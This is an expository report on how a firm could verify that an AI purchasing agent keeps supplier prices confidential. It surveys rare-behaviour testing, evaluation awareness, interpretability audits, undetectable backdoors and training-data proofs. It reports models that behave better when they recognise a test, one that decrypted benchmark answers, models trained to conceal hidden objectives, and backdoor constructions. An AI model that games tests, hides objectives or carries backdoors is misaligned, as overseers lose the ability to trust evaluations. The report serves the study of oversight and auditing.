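Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare behaviour by reaching it in stages. Their method, RARETRAP, generates random prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into text using a second language model's vocabulary. It sends a batch of these prompts to the model being tested, keeps the fraction with the most severe responses, and generates variations on them that produce responses at least as severe. It repeats this until some responses reach the target severity. Multiplying the fractions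 gives the estimated overall probability. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth reach the target severity after three stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a tester sampling directly would need 5,000 prompts on average to see one case.

RARETRAP needs only the target's responses, so an outsider could use it. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained probability estimates with as few as 200 prompts. They studied excessive length and, in the open models, repetition. Both come in degrees, so the method can approach them gradually. To use it on a leak, the supplier would need a scale that runs from a discreet refusal through vague hints to exact figures, and an agent might go straight from refusing to giving exact figures. The estimates apply only to the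 artificial source of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues offer them as a way to compare models, not as rates in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

More tests and better statistics do not help if the agent behaves well only because it recognises the tests. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the agent mentions it.

The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of evaluation is to count how often it mentions being tested, but the count can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's tests of two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested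 that the newer model was less aware.

Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested, using natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the readings showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. They showed it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common test of coding ability, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for training. Anthropic warns that individual readings can be wrong because the tool sometimes invents details. Random errors would not produce such a large gap between tests and real use, but the tool might be more likely to report awareness wrongly when text looks like a test.

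The most recent figures are for the model that Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, again under two names (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires internal readings that connect the awareness to a concrete choice, so these shares are not comparable with the 16% and 26% above. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

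Smaller open models are less able to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 of them to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in earlier work. On prompts where test-like formatting no longer went along with being a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well, mostly by recognising the look of a benchmark, dropped to about chance.

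A supplier can use this by writing its tests as ordinary purchasing emails. Donnelly and colleagues have some evidence that a test's appearance matters for a more capable model too. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. When its instructions repeated this rule, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but to only 0.2% on a test set in a simulated workplace. The 0.2% probably understates how often it recognised the workplace test, since before this training, the model mentioned being tested in 13.5% of cases there.

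### Whether recognition changes conduct

If an agent recognises a test but behaves exactly as it otherwise would, the test still gives the supplier good evidence. Recognising a test changed agents' behaviour a lot in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one of the larger effects. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a few days' work on a single task, chosen because an earlier comparison had made it look the most revealing. If the result holds up, a supplier's evidence about one version of a model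 may not carry over to the next.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal awareness of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card that describes one such experiment. When Anthropic suppressed one internal pattern associated with being tested, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. In early tests by Apollo, an outside group, the same model voiced its awareness of being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work. OpenAI also says that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

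On the other side, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and others, who added or removed statements of awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. This may mean that many models do not act on what they recognise. But deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not necessarily delete the recognition behind it, so the study is better evidence about stated awareness than about unstated awareness.

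Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests and varied how the prompt described the situation. The models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real, so the models may have been reacting to any sign that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one of them. Most of the study's measures of awareness were only weakly related to one another, and the researchers conclude that no single score can stand in for safety in real use.

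Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Using internal readings on an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently believed that the environment was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, yet complied with the request anyway. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. An agent that realises the supplier's price list is invented might likewise hand it over because it sees no harm in it. A breach in testing is therefore not conclusive either, though a supplier with 90,000 at stake would be wise to treat it as real.

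The agent's behaviour might also depend on features of a task other than whether it is a test. Suppose it guarded the prices of a firm that makes tractor parts but was careless with those of a firm that makes weapons parts. An arms supplier that tested it with an invented price list for tractor parts would then learn little about how it would treat the supplier's own prices.

### What a pass is worth

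A pass is weaker evidence of commitment if uncommitted agents can recognise the tests. Suppose a committed agent passes the whole set of tests with probability 0.99, and an uncommitted agent that does not recognise them passes with probability 0.05. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or about 20. If the supplier began with even odds, a pass raises its probability that the agent is committed to about 0.95, above its threshold of 0.9. If uncommitted agents often recognise the tests and pass with probability 0.80, the ratio falls to about 1.24, and a pass raises that probability to only about 0.55.

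If uncommitted agents recognise the tests even occasionally, a pass may be too weak as evidence of commitment. Suppose an uncommitted agent always passes when it recognises the set of tests and otherwise passes 5% of the time. For a pass to raise the probability of commitment from 0.5 to 0.9, uncommitted agents must pass no more than 11% of the time, so they can recognise the tests in no more than about 6% of cases. If they recognised the tests in 43% of cases, a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.68.

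Repeating the test would help little, because with a likelihood ratio of 1.24 the supplier would need eleven independent passes in a row to reach a probability of 0.9. The passes would probably not be independent, since an agent that recognises one staged offer from a competitor is likely to recognise the next, especially if the same people wrote both.

Like peralice, the supplier can run each test with and without a line that identifies it as a test. If the agent behaves better with the line, its clean results overstate how well it would behave in use. If its behaviour does not change, the supplier learns less, because the agent may have recognised the test without the line.

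A better approach is to make the test indistinguishable from use. Once the agent is at work, the supplier can ask an associate to write to it posing as a prospective competitor, through the same address a real one would use. This also tests the agent the manufacturer is actually running. To limit the risk, the supplier could start by sharing only last year's price list with the agent. But the supplier can make only a few such enquiries before they look odd. If it makes one a month for a year and nothing leaks, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is still 22%.

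## Reading the commitment from the model's internals

If the supplier could read the agent's procedure for deciding what to disclose, it would not have to infer that procedure from samples of behaviour. Game theorists study what such reading would make possible in open-source games. In these games, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code before choosing an action, as Danielson's programs did.

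In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Players who cannot see each other's plans both defect, because each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each then gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

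That program is fragile because one extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. A more robust program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. When it faces a copy of itself, each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, which is the problem that could make Danielson's programs loop forever. Critch and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that the two copies cooperate if the length limit is large enough.

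The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, then by the theorem the system can also prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The proof system can establish from the code that if P has a proof, then P is true, because the program would find the proof and cooperate. So a proof of P exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

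Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who can only partly see each other's programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They prove that equilibria without randomising then have exactly the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. The replacement leaves the other player's response unchanged, so a player gains as much by defecting as it would in the ordinary game. One of their examples is black-box testing, in which a player sees only a program's answers to test questions and cannot detect changes in how it behaves otherwise. By the same reasoning, an inspection helps the supplier only if it can distinguish a model that leaks from one that doesn't.

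### Why weights are hard to read

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed that language models can already play open-source games by writing programs and reading their opponents' programs. But the manufacturer's agent's conduct comes from billions of weights, not a short program. In one sense the weights are a complete description, because together with the software that runs them, they determine the probability of every possible reply to every possible message.

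Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call the difficulty of reading a model's weights a "representational bottleneck". The weights are a very long list of numbers with no structure that another agent could interpret. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, would also change the list without changing the model's replies.

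Anyone with the weights can compute what the model does with a given message, but the supplier wants to know about all messages. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, which is too many to test. Lin and colleagues note that Rice's theorem also rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property. The theorem does not strictly apply to a model with a limit on input length, since someone could in principle test every input, but this is impossible in practice.

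### What each tool takes in and returns

Interpretability researchers try to summarize a model's internals in a form people can read. Most of their tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Unlike weights, activations change with every token.

Single units in a model rarely match a single human concept, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes features as virtual neurons. To learn what a feature stands for, a researcher looks at the texts that activate it most. An auditor working for the supplier might find that a feature for confidential information is active when the agent turns down a competitor.

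Another method compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 random texts and subtracted the earlier version's activations from the later one's at each of the first five tokens. They averaged the differences and converted the averages into related words. They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference, the model answered a request for a joke with a cake-baking method.

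An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when attached. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used one to make a model describe how fine-tuning had changed its weights. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to favour a different hidden topic. They then trained a single adapter so that any copy, with the adapter attached, would correctly name its topic when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new copy with an unknown topic and ask what the topic is.

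A natural language autoencoder, the tool Anthropic used to look for unspoken awareness of tests, turns a model's activations into text. It consists of two copies of the model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must be informative.

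The weakness in this theory is that the two copies train together, so a false phrase can score well if the second copy has learned what it stands for. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore distinguishes good reconstruction from faithful explanation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the explanation quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training goes on, explanations predict the model's behaviour better but contain more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed ways to reduce false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, but also found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm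 them by other means. The supplier should likewise give little weight to a single explanation suggesting that the agent is thinking about protecting its prices.

### What auditors have found

To measure how well such tools work, researchers plant something in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to please reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. Anthropic first taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal why. It also exploited some of the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a set of separate behaviors.

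Three of the four teams of auditors identified the objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. One researcher on the best team found the revealing training data in 90 minutes by searching sparse autoencoder features for signs of worrying behaviour. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well.

Features helped more when the auditor started from a behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model biases. Anthropic switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the problem.

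Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI investigator. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents describing them, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Applying all four combinations to each behaviour produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

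| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
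| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations, but they need more control over the model than a supplier emailing it would have. Results also depended on how the model was trained. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

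Some failures came from the investigator rather than the tool. In one case, sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, a good clue, since the model was faking solutions to programming tests. The investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably make better use of such clues. But the targets may have been unusually easy to investigate, because each had been deliberately trained to have one narrow behaviour.

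Natural language autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate to between 12% and 15% in a version of the blind auditing game where the auditor had no access to the training data. Without them, the rate stayed under 3% even when the auditor used other interpretability tools. The auditor still missed the objective at least 85% of the time with the autoencoders.

Activation differences reveal narrow fine-tuning more readily than broad training. Minder and colleagues gave these differences to an investigator built on GPT-5, which identified the broad subject of fine-tuning in 91% of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and finer details in 30%. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified the subject in 39% and finer details in 1%, even with ten times as many exchanges. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Even narrow training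 became hard to read when the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data.

Adapters have also improved. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on a much wider range of behaviours, and AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with it. The next-best tool in the paper's comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small. Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on a replica of the model from the blind auditing game. With the adapter, the replica's answers revealed 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never its underlying objective.

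### Confirming a promise and excluding exceptions

The auditors in these experiments were looking for undeclared behaviour. But the supplier already knows what the agent is supposed to do, and wants to confirm that the agent withholds confidential prices and to rule out exceptions, such as leaking them to one favoured competitor.

Confirming the rule should be easier than the auditors' task, because the supplier starts with the hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one. But an exception to the rule is undeclared, so the auditor has to search for it, as in the experiments.

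Suppose that an agent with a hidden exception will break the promise and that any other agent will keep it. An audit finds the exception with probability s, if there is one, and raises a false alarm about a sound agent with probability f. A clean audit then has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − f) / (1 − s).

If the supplier starts at k = 0.6 and there are no false alarms, a clean audit with s = 0.58 raises k to 0.78. With s = 0.222, the figure for AuditBench's hardest models, k rises only to 0.66. For k to reach the supplier's threshold of 0.9, the audit would have to find at least five in six exceptions.

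False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence. If the audit also flags a third of sound agents, then with s at 0.58, a clean result raises k only to 0.70. AuditBench does not measure the false alarm rate, because its investigator always makes ten guesses and every model it tests has a hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter often reports behaviours from its own training that the model does not have. The adapter mentioned hiding abilities in 33.0% of its responses for two models trained to do this, and in 15.8% of its responses for models with other hidden behaviours.

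Exceptions can also be harder to find than general habits. One AuditBench behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, much as an agent might leak prices to one firm. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that read activations helped. Getting the model to write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look.

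Goel and colleagues tested this difficulty with a model that brought up its hidden topic only after a message that began with a secret code. On one model, their adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming the topics, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model. When they trained an adapter to report the three digits that identified the code, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. An adapter might therefore reveal that an agent sometimes discloses prices, but not what makes it do so. The supplier could reasonably refuse to deal with such an agent, but it could not tell the manufacturer what to fix.

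A tool may detect the expected topic without showing how the model acts on it. Fine-tuning a model either to protect suppliers' prices or to leak them would involve many documents about confidential prices, so activation differences could yield the same words in both cases. If a trace is equally likely in either case, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it doesn't help to tell them apart. A missing trace is no better as evidence, because a developer might have taught discretion as part of broad training that leaves no detectable trace.

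Switching features on and off, as Anthropic did with the chocolate recipes, would give the supplier better evidence about the commitment's force. An auditor could have a copy of the agent refuse a competitor's request, find which features were active, and suppress them one at a time. If the agent discloses the prices only when the auditor suppresses a feature for confidentiality, that feature helped hold them back. If suppressing a feature for being tested has the same effect, the supplier should worry that the agent would disclose the prices outside a test. The experiment explains refusals only of the messages tested, and a differently worded message might activate other features.

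An audit of the weights can show at most a general habit of keeping confidences, because the agent made this particular promise after training.

### What the backdoor theorems prove

A dishonest developer might hide an exception so well that no auditor could find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden triggers that work with a secret key. Whoever has the key can slightly change any input to get the output they want, while the model appears normal to everyone else. The paper's theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse.

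One theorem applies to checkers who can only send inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, an assumption behind much of everyday cryptography, then whoever supplies the classifier can plant a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Under this assumption, even a very large number of behavioural tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

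Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The result covers only two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer and randomly drawn weights. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a faint pattern in random data.

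The stronger result does not carry over directly to language models because it needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models do not have, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended it to deep networks that their developer has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how. With a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text, they also cover language models. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the obfuscation they need is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes beyond single-layer networks without using obfuscation, and its notion of undetectability does not depend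 on limits to the checker's computing power.

None of the tools described here is guaranteed to find a backdoor in an ordinary language model, though these results do not prove that one would escape an auditor who can read the weights. Goel and colleagues' failure with three-digit codes suggests that detection is also hard in practice. If an audit cannot detect a backdoor, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether one exists, and the supplier has to rely on its prior view of the developer. A developer that has never heard of the supplier has no reason to target its prices in particular, but a backdoor that released any confidential text would be useful against many firms.

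Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive further training. They suggest that the developer instead prove that it trained the model honestly, including how it chose the random numbers. The checker would then verify how the weights were produced, without having to find a backdoor in them.

### Who could carry out the audit

All four tools need access that the supplier does not have. Sparse and natural language autoencoders need the model's activations, activation differences need two versions of the model, and adapters need the weights. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has these. Kalavasis and colleagues write that developers are reluctant to share weights because others could learn trade secrets from them and could sometimes recover private training data. The supplier might also want the weights kept secret so that competitors can't search the model privately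 for weaknesses.

If the manufacturer uses an open-weight model, the supplier can inspect it without anyone's permission. Anthropic has released trained natural language autoencoders for several such models, and Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters. The supplier would still need expertise, computing power, and any changes the manufacturer made through fine-tuning.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Audits like these can catch problems that a developer did not intend. They provide less assurance when the developer is dishonest, because it could leave a bad result out of its report.

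An independent auditor could examine the model under a confidentiality agreement and give the supplier a signed report. The supplier would then have to trust the auditor's honesty as well as its skill. Suppose the auditor is honest with probability h and otherwise passes every model. If an honest audit finds a hidden exception with probability s and never raises a false alarm, a pass has a likelihood ratio of

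1 / (1 − hs).

For a pass to raise the supplier's k from 0.6 to 0.9, hs has to be at least five sixths. An auditor that never misses an exception but has only an 80% chance of being honest is not good enough, because a pass would raise k only to 0.88. If h and s are equal, each has to be at least about 0.91.

The supplier could learn about s by having the auditor examine some sound models and some with planted exceptions, without saying which are which. The test would also measure false alarms, but an auditor who finds planted exceptions may still miss ones that arise by accident or that a skilled developer has hidden. The auditor's honesty is harder to measure. It would help if the supplier chose the auditor and paid the same fee whatever the result, or if two auditors with no ties to each other examined the same model.

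The auditor also has to check for the specific commitment, in the version of the model that the manufacturer uses. A general report on the developer's model might cover deception and sabotage but not whether the model keeps a supplier's prices from competitors. It might also miss changes made by the manufacturer, such as fine-tuning on its own purchasing emails, which can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters to report such side effects, using 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. The adapters could also describe changes in models and safety categories that they had not seen in training. They reported whether a model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, so an auditor would need new examples to train one that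 reports on confidentiality. That adapter could then give a quick first check each time the manufacturer fine-tunes its agent.

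## Checking the data that trained the commitment

An auditor who examines only the finished weights has to guess what the developer may have trained into them. The developer can narrow the search by sharing the training data. In Anthropic's blind auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without that data.

The supplier would most like to see the examples that taught the agent discretion, perhaps 3,000 short conversations in which somebody asks for a firm's confidential figures and the agent declines. Training-data disclosure means showing a checker such data, and sometimes the training procedure as well.

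To rely on the disclosure, the supplier has to infer that these data, and no others that matter, produced the agent's weights. It also has to infer that training on such data produces a model that keeps confidences. If the supplier is 95% sure of the first inference and, given that, 90% sure of the second, the disclosure supports a probability of only about 0.86 that the agent will keep the promise, which is below the 0.9 the supplier needs.

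### Proof-of-Training-Data

A checker could confirm which data trained a model by repeating the whole training run, but this would take as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a set of checks called Proof-of-Training-Data that requires less compute.

1. The developer computes a hash of every training example, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed.
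2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example would reshuffle everything, so a developer cannot easily work backwards from finished weights to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced them.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the checker the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
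4. The checker runs a cheap test on every segment between checkpoints and repeats the training of any segment that looks suspicious.

The cheap test relies on temporary overfitting. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Let L(d, W) be the loss of weights W on example d, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. The memorisation of d is then

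M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − L(d, W).

For examples in a given segment, M should jump at the checkpoint that follows it. Invented checkpoints lack this jump.

An outside party can use the same measurements to estimate the largest share of the claimed examples that the developer could have skipped. Skipped examples should look like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should have jumps in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. If only 4% of the claimed examples fall in that range, the developer can have skipped at most about 0.04/0.10, or 40%, of the claimed examples.

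Repeating a segment of training rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because hardware introduces small rounding differences. The checker therefore accepts a segment if the difference between the recomputed and reported weights is small compared with how much the weights changed during the segment.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (weights), and on Pythia models with up to a billion. The new tests used 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the compute for repeating segments. They detected both transcripts spliced together from two training runs and fake checkpoints made to hide the splice. When the researchers secretly added 5% of data from a different source to one segment, the weights changed unusually much during that segment, and repeating it confirmed the discrepancy.

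The method can miss a backdoor because it does not catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct edits to the weights. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output, because the data do not exist in advance. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to shape how models behave.

Proof-of-Training-Data is better at showing that the training data included a given example than at showing that it included nothing else. A checker can run the overfitting test on the 3,000 conversations about confidentiality and compare them with similar ones that the developer kept out of training, but the checker cannot test a conversation that nobody disclosed.

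### Repeating every step

A checker can leave less room for hidden data by repeating more of the training and requiring an exact match. An exact match is hard to get because computers usually round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe software that makes every machine add in the same order. They used it to train a model with 1.61 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and should get identical weights.

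The original run used 48 processors for about 28 days. Checking all of it at the same speed on one such processor would take more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to each certify a few of the 80,957 steps. Few commercial developers would publish everything this check requires.

Fine-tuning is much easier to check. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers a client that pays an untrusted firm to fine-tune a model. The firm records each step and seals the records with hashes. After the records are sealed, the auditor chooses steps at random, restores the preceding checkpoint and repeats the computation. In a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers planted two false reports and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps accepted the first seven and caught a false report on the eighth. Targeted checks caught the other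 two faults.

Random sampling is likely to miss a single bad step. If one of 200 steps is bad, a random sample of ten will include it 5% of the time. With five bad steps, the chance of including at least one is 23%, or 55% if the auditor also counts the steps it has to repeat from the last checkpoint to reach each sampled step. Xia and colleagues tried favouring steps with unusual reported figures. This cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the cheater had altered the learning rate, but increased it by 38% when the cheater had skipped updates without leaving unusual figures.

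The supplier's auditor has little reason to check only a sample of the training steps, because repeating the entire fine-tuning would take under a quarter of an hour. At 32 examples a step, two passes through 3,000 conversations take about 190 steps, and repeating a step on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.6 seconds. An exact match throughout would show that training on the recorded data turned the starting weights into the finished ones.

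The auditor would need the data, the model, and matching hardware and software. The manufacturer would have to train in an exactly repeatable mode, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%. The audit would still pass harmful data that the manufacturer recorded honestly, because it checks only that the computation matches the record.

### Proofs that hide the data

A manufacturer that refuses to show anyone its data or weights could still use a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The manufacturer first publishes short values that fix the data and weights without disclosing them. It then expresses the training computation as equations between polynomials, which the checker tests at random points.

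Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the checker picks a point at random from F possibilities, a false equation passes with probability at most d/F. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an F of about 2²⁵⁴, so cheating has a negligible chance of success even over a great many checks.

A proof covers only the statement written into its equations. Liao and colleagues prove that each step of fine-tuning was computed correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the steps to a committed dataset and a declared set of rules. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a proof of training, but the system proves how a finished model scores on a text.

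| System | What an accepted proof establishes | Model size and cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Declared fine-tuning on committed data turned public starting weights into the released ones | Size not given; 17–31 seconds of proving per step; under 0.2 seconds to check | How the starting weights were trained; whether the data are good |
| Liao and colleagues | The computations in fine-tuning were correct | 3–13 billion parameters; 122–249 seconds per example, plus 156–554 for commitments; under 4 seconds to check | Earlier training; whether the data are good |
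| Liang and colleagues | A committed model gets a stated score on text the auditor chose afterwards | 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 at 13 billion, plus commitments; under 0.5 seconds to check | All of the training |

The figures from Akgül and colleagues should be read with caution. Their batches contain 64 examples, so their fastest setting takes about a quarter of a second per example, hundreds of times less than Liao and colleagues measured. Akgül and colleagues don't name their model, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is real.

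By the slower figures, proving one pass through 3,000 examples, one at a time, would take almost ten days for the 3-billion-parameter model and four weeks for the slowest 13-billion-parameter one. If the manufacturer let an auditor see its data, the auditor could check the same fine-tuning in minutes.

The system of Liang and colleagues is closer to a behavioural test of a sealed model. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. An auditor could choose replies that refuse to disclose prices and check that the model assigns them a high probability. It could also choose one of the 3,000 conversations, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. The proving times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete proof for a working model may take longer.

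In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This guarantee does not rule out exposure to other datasets.

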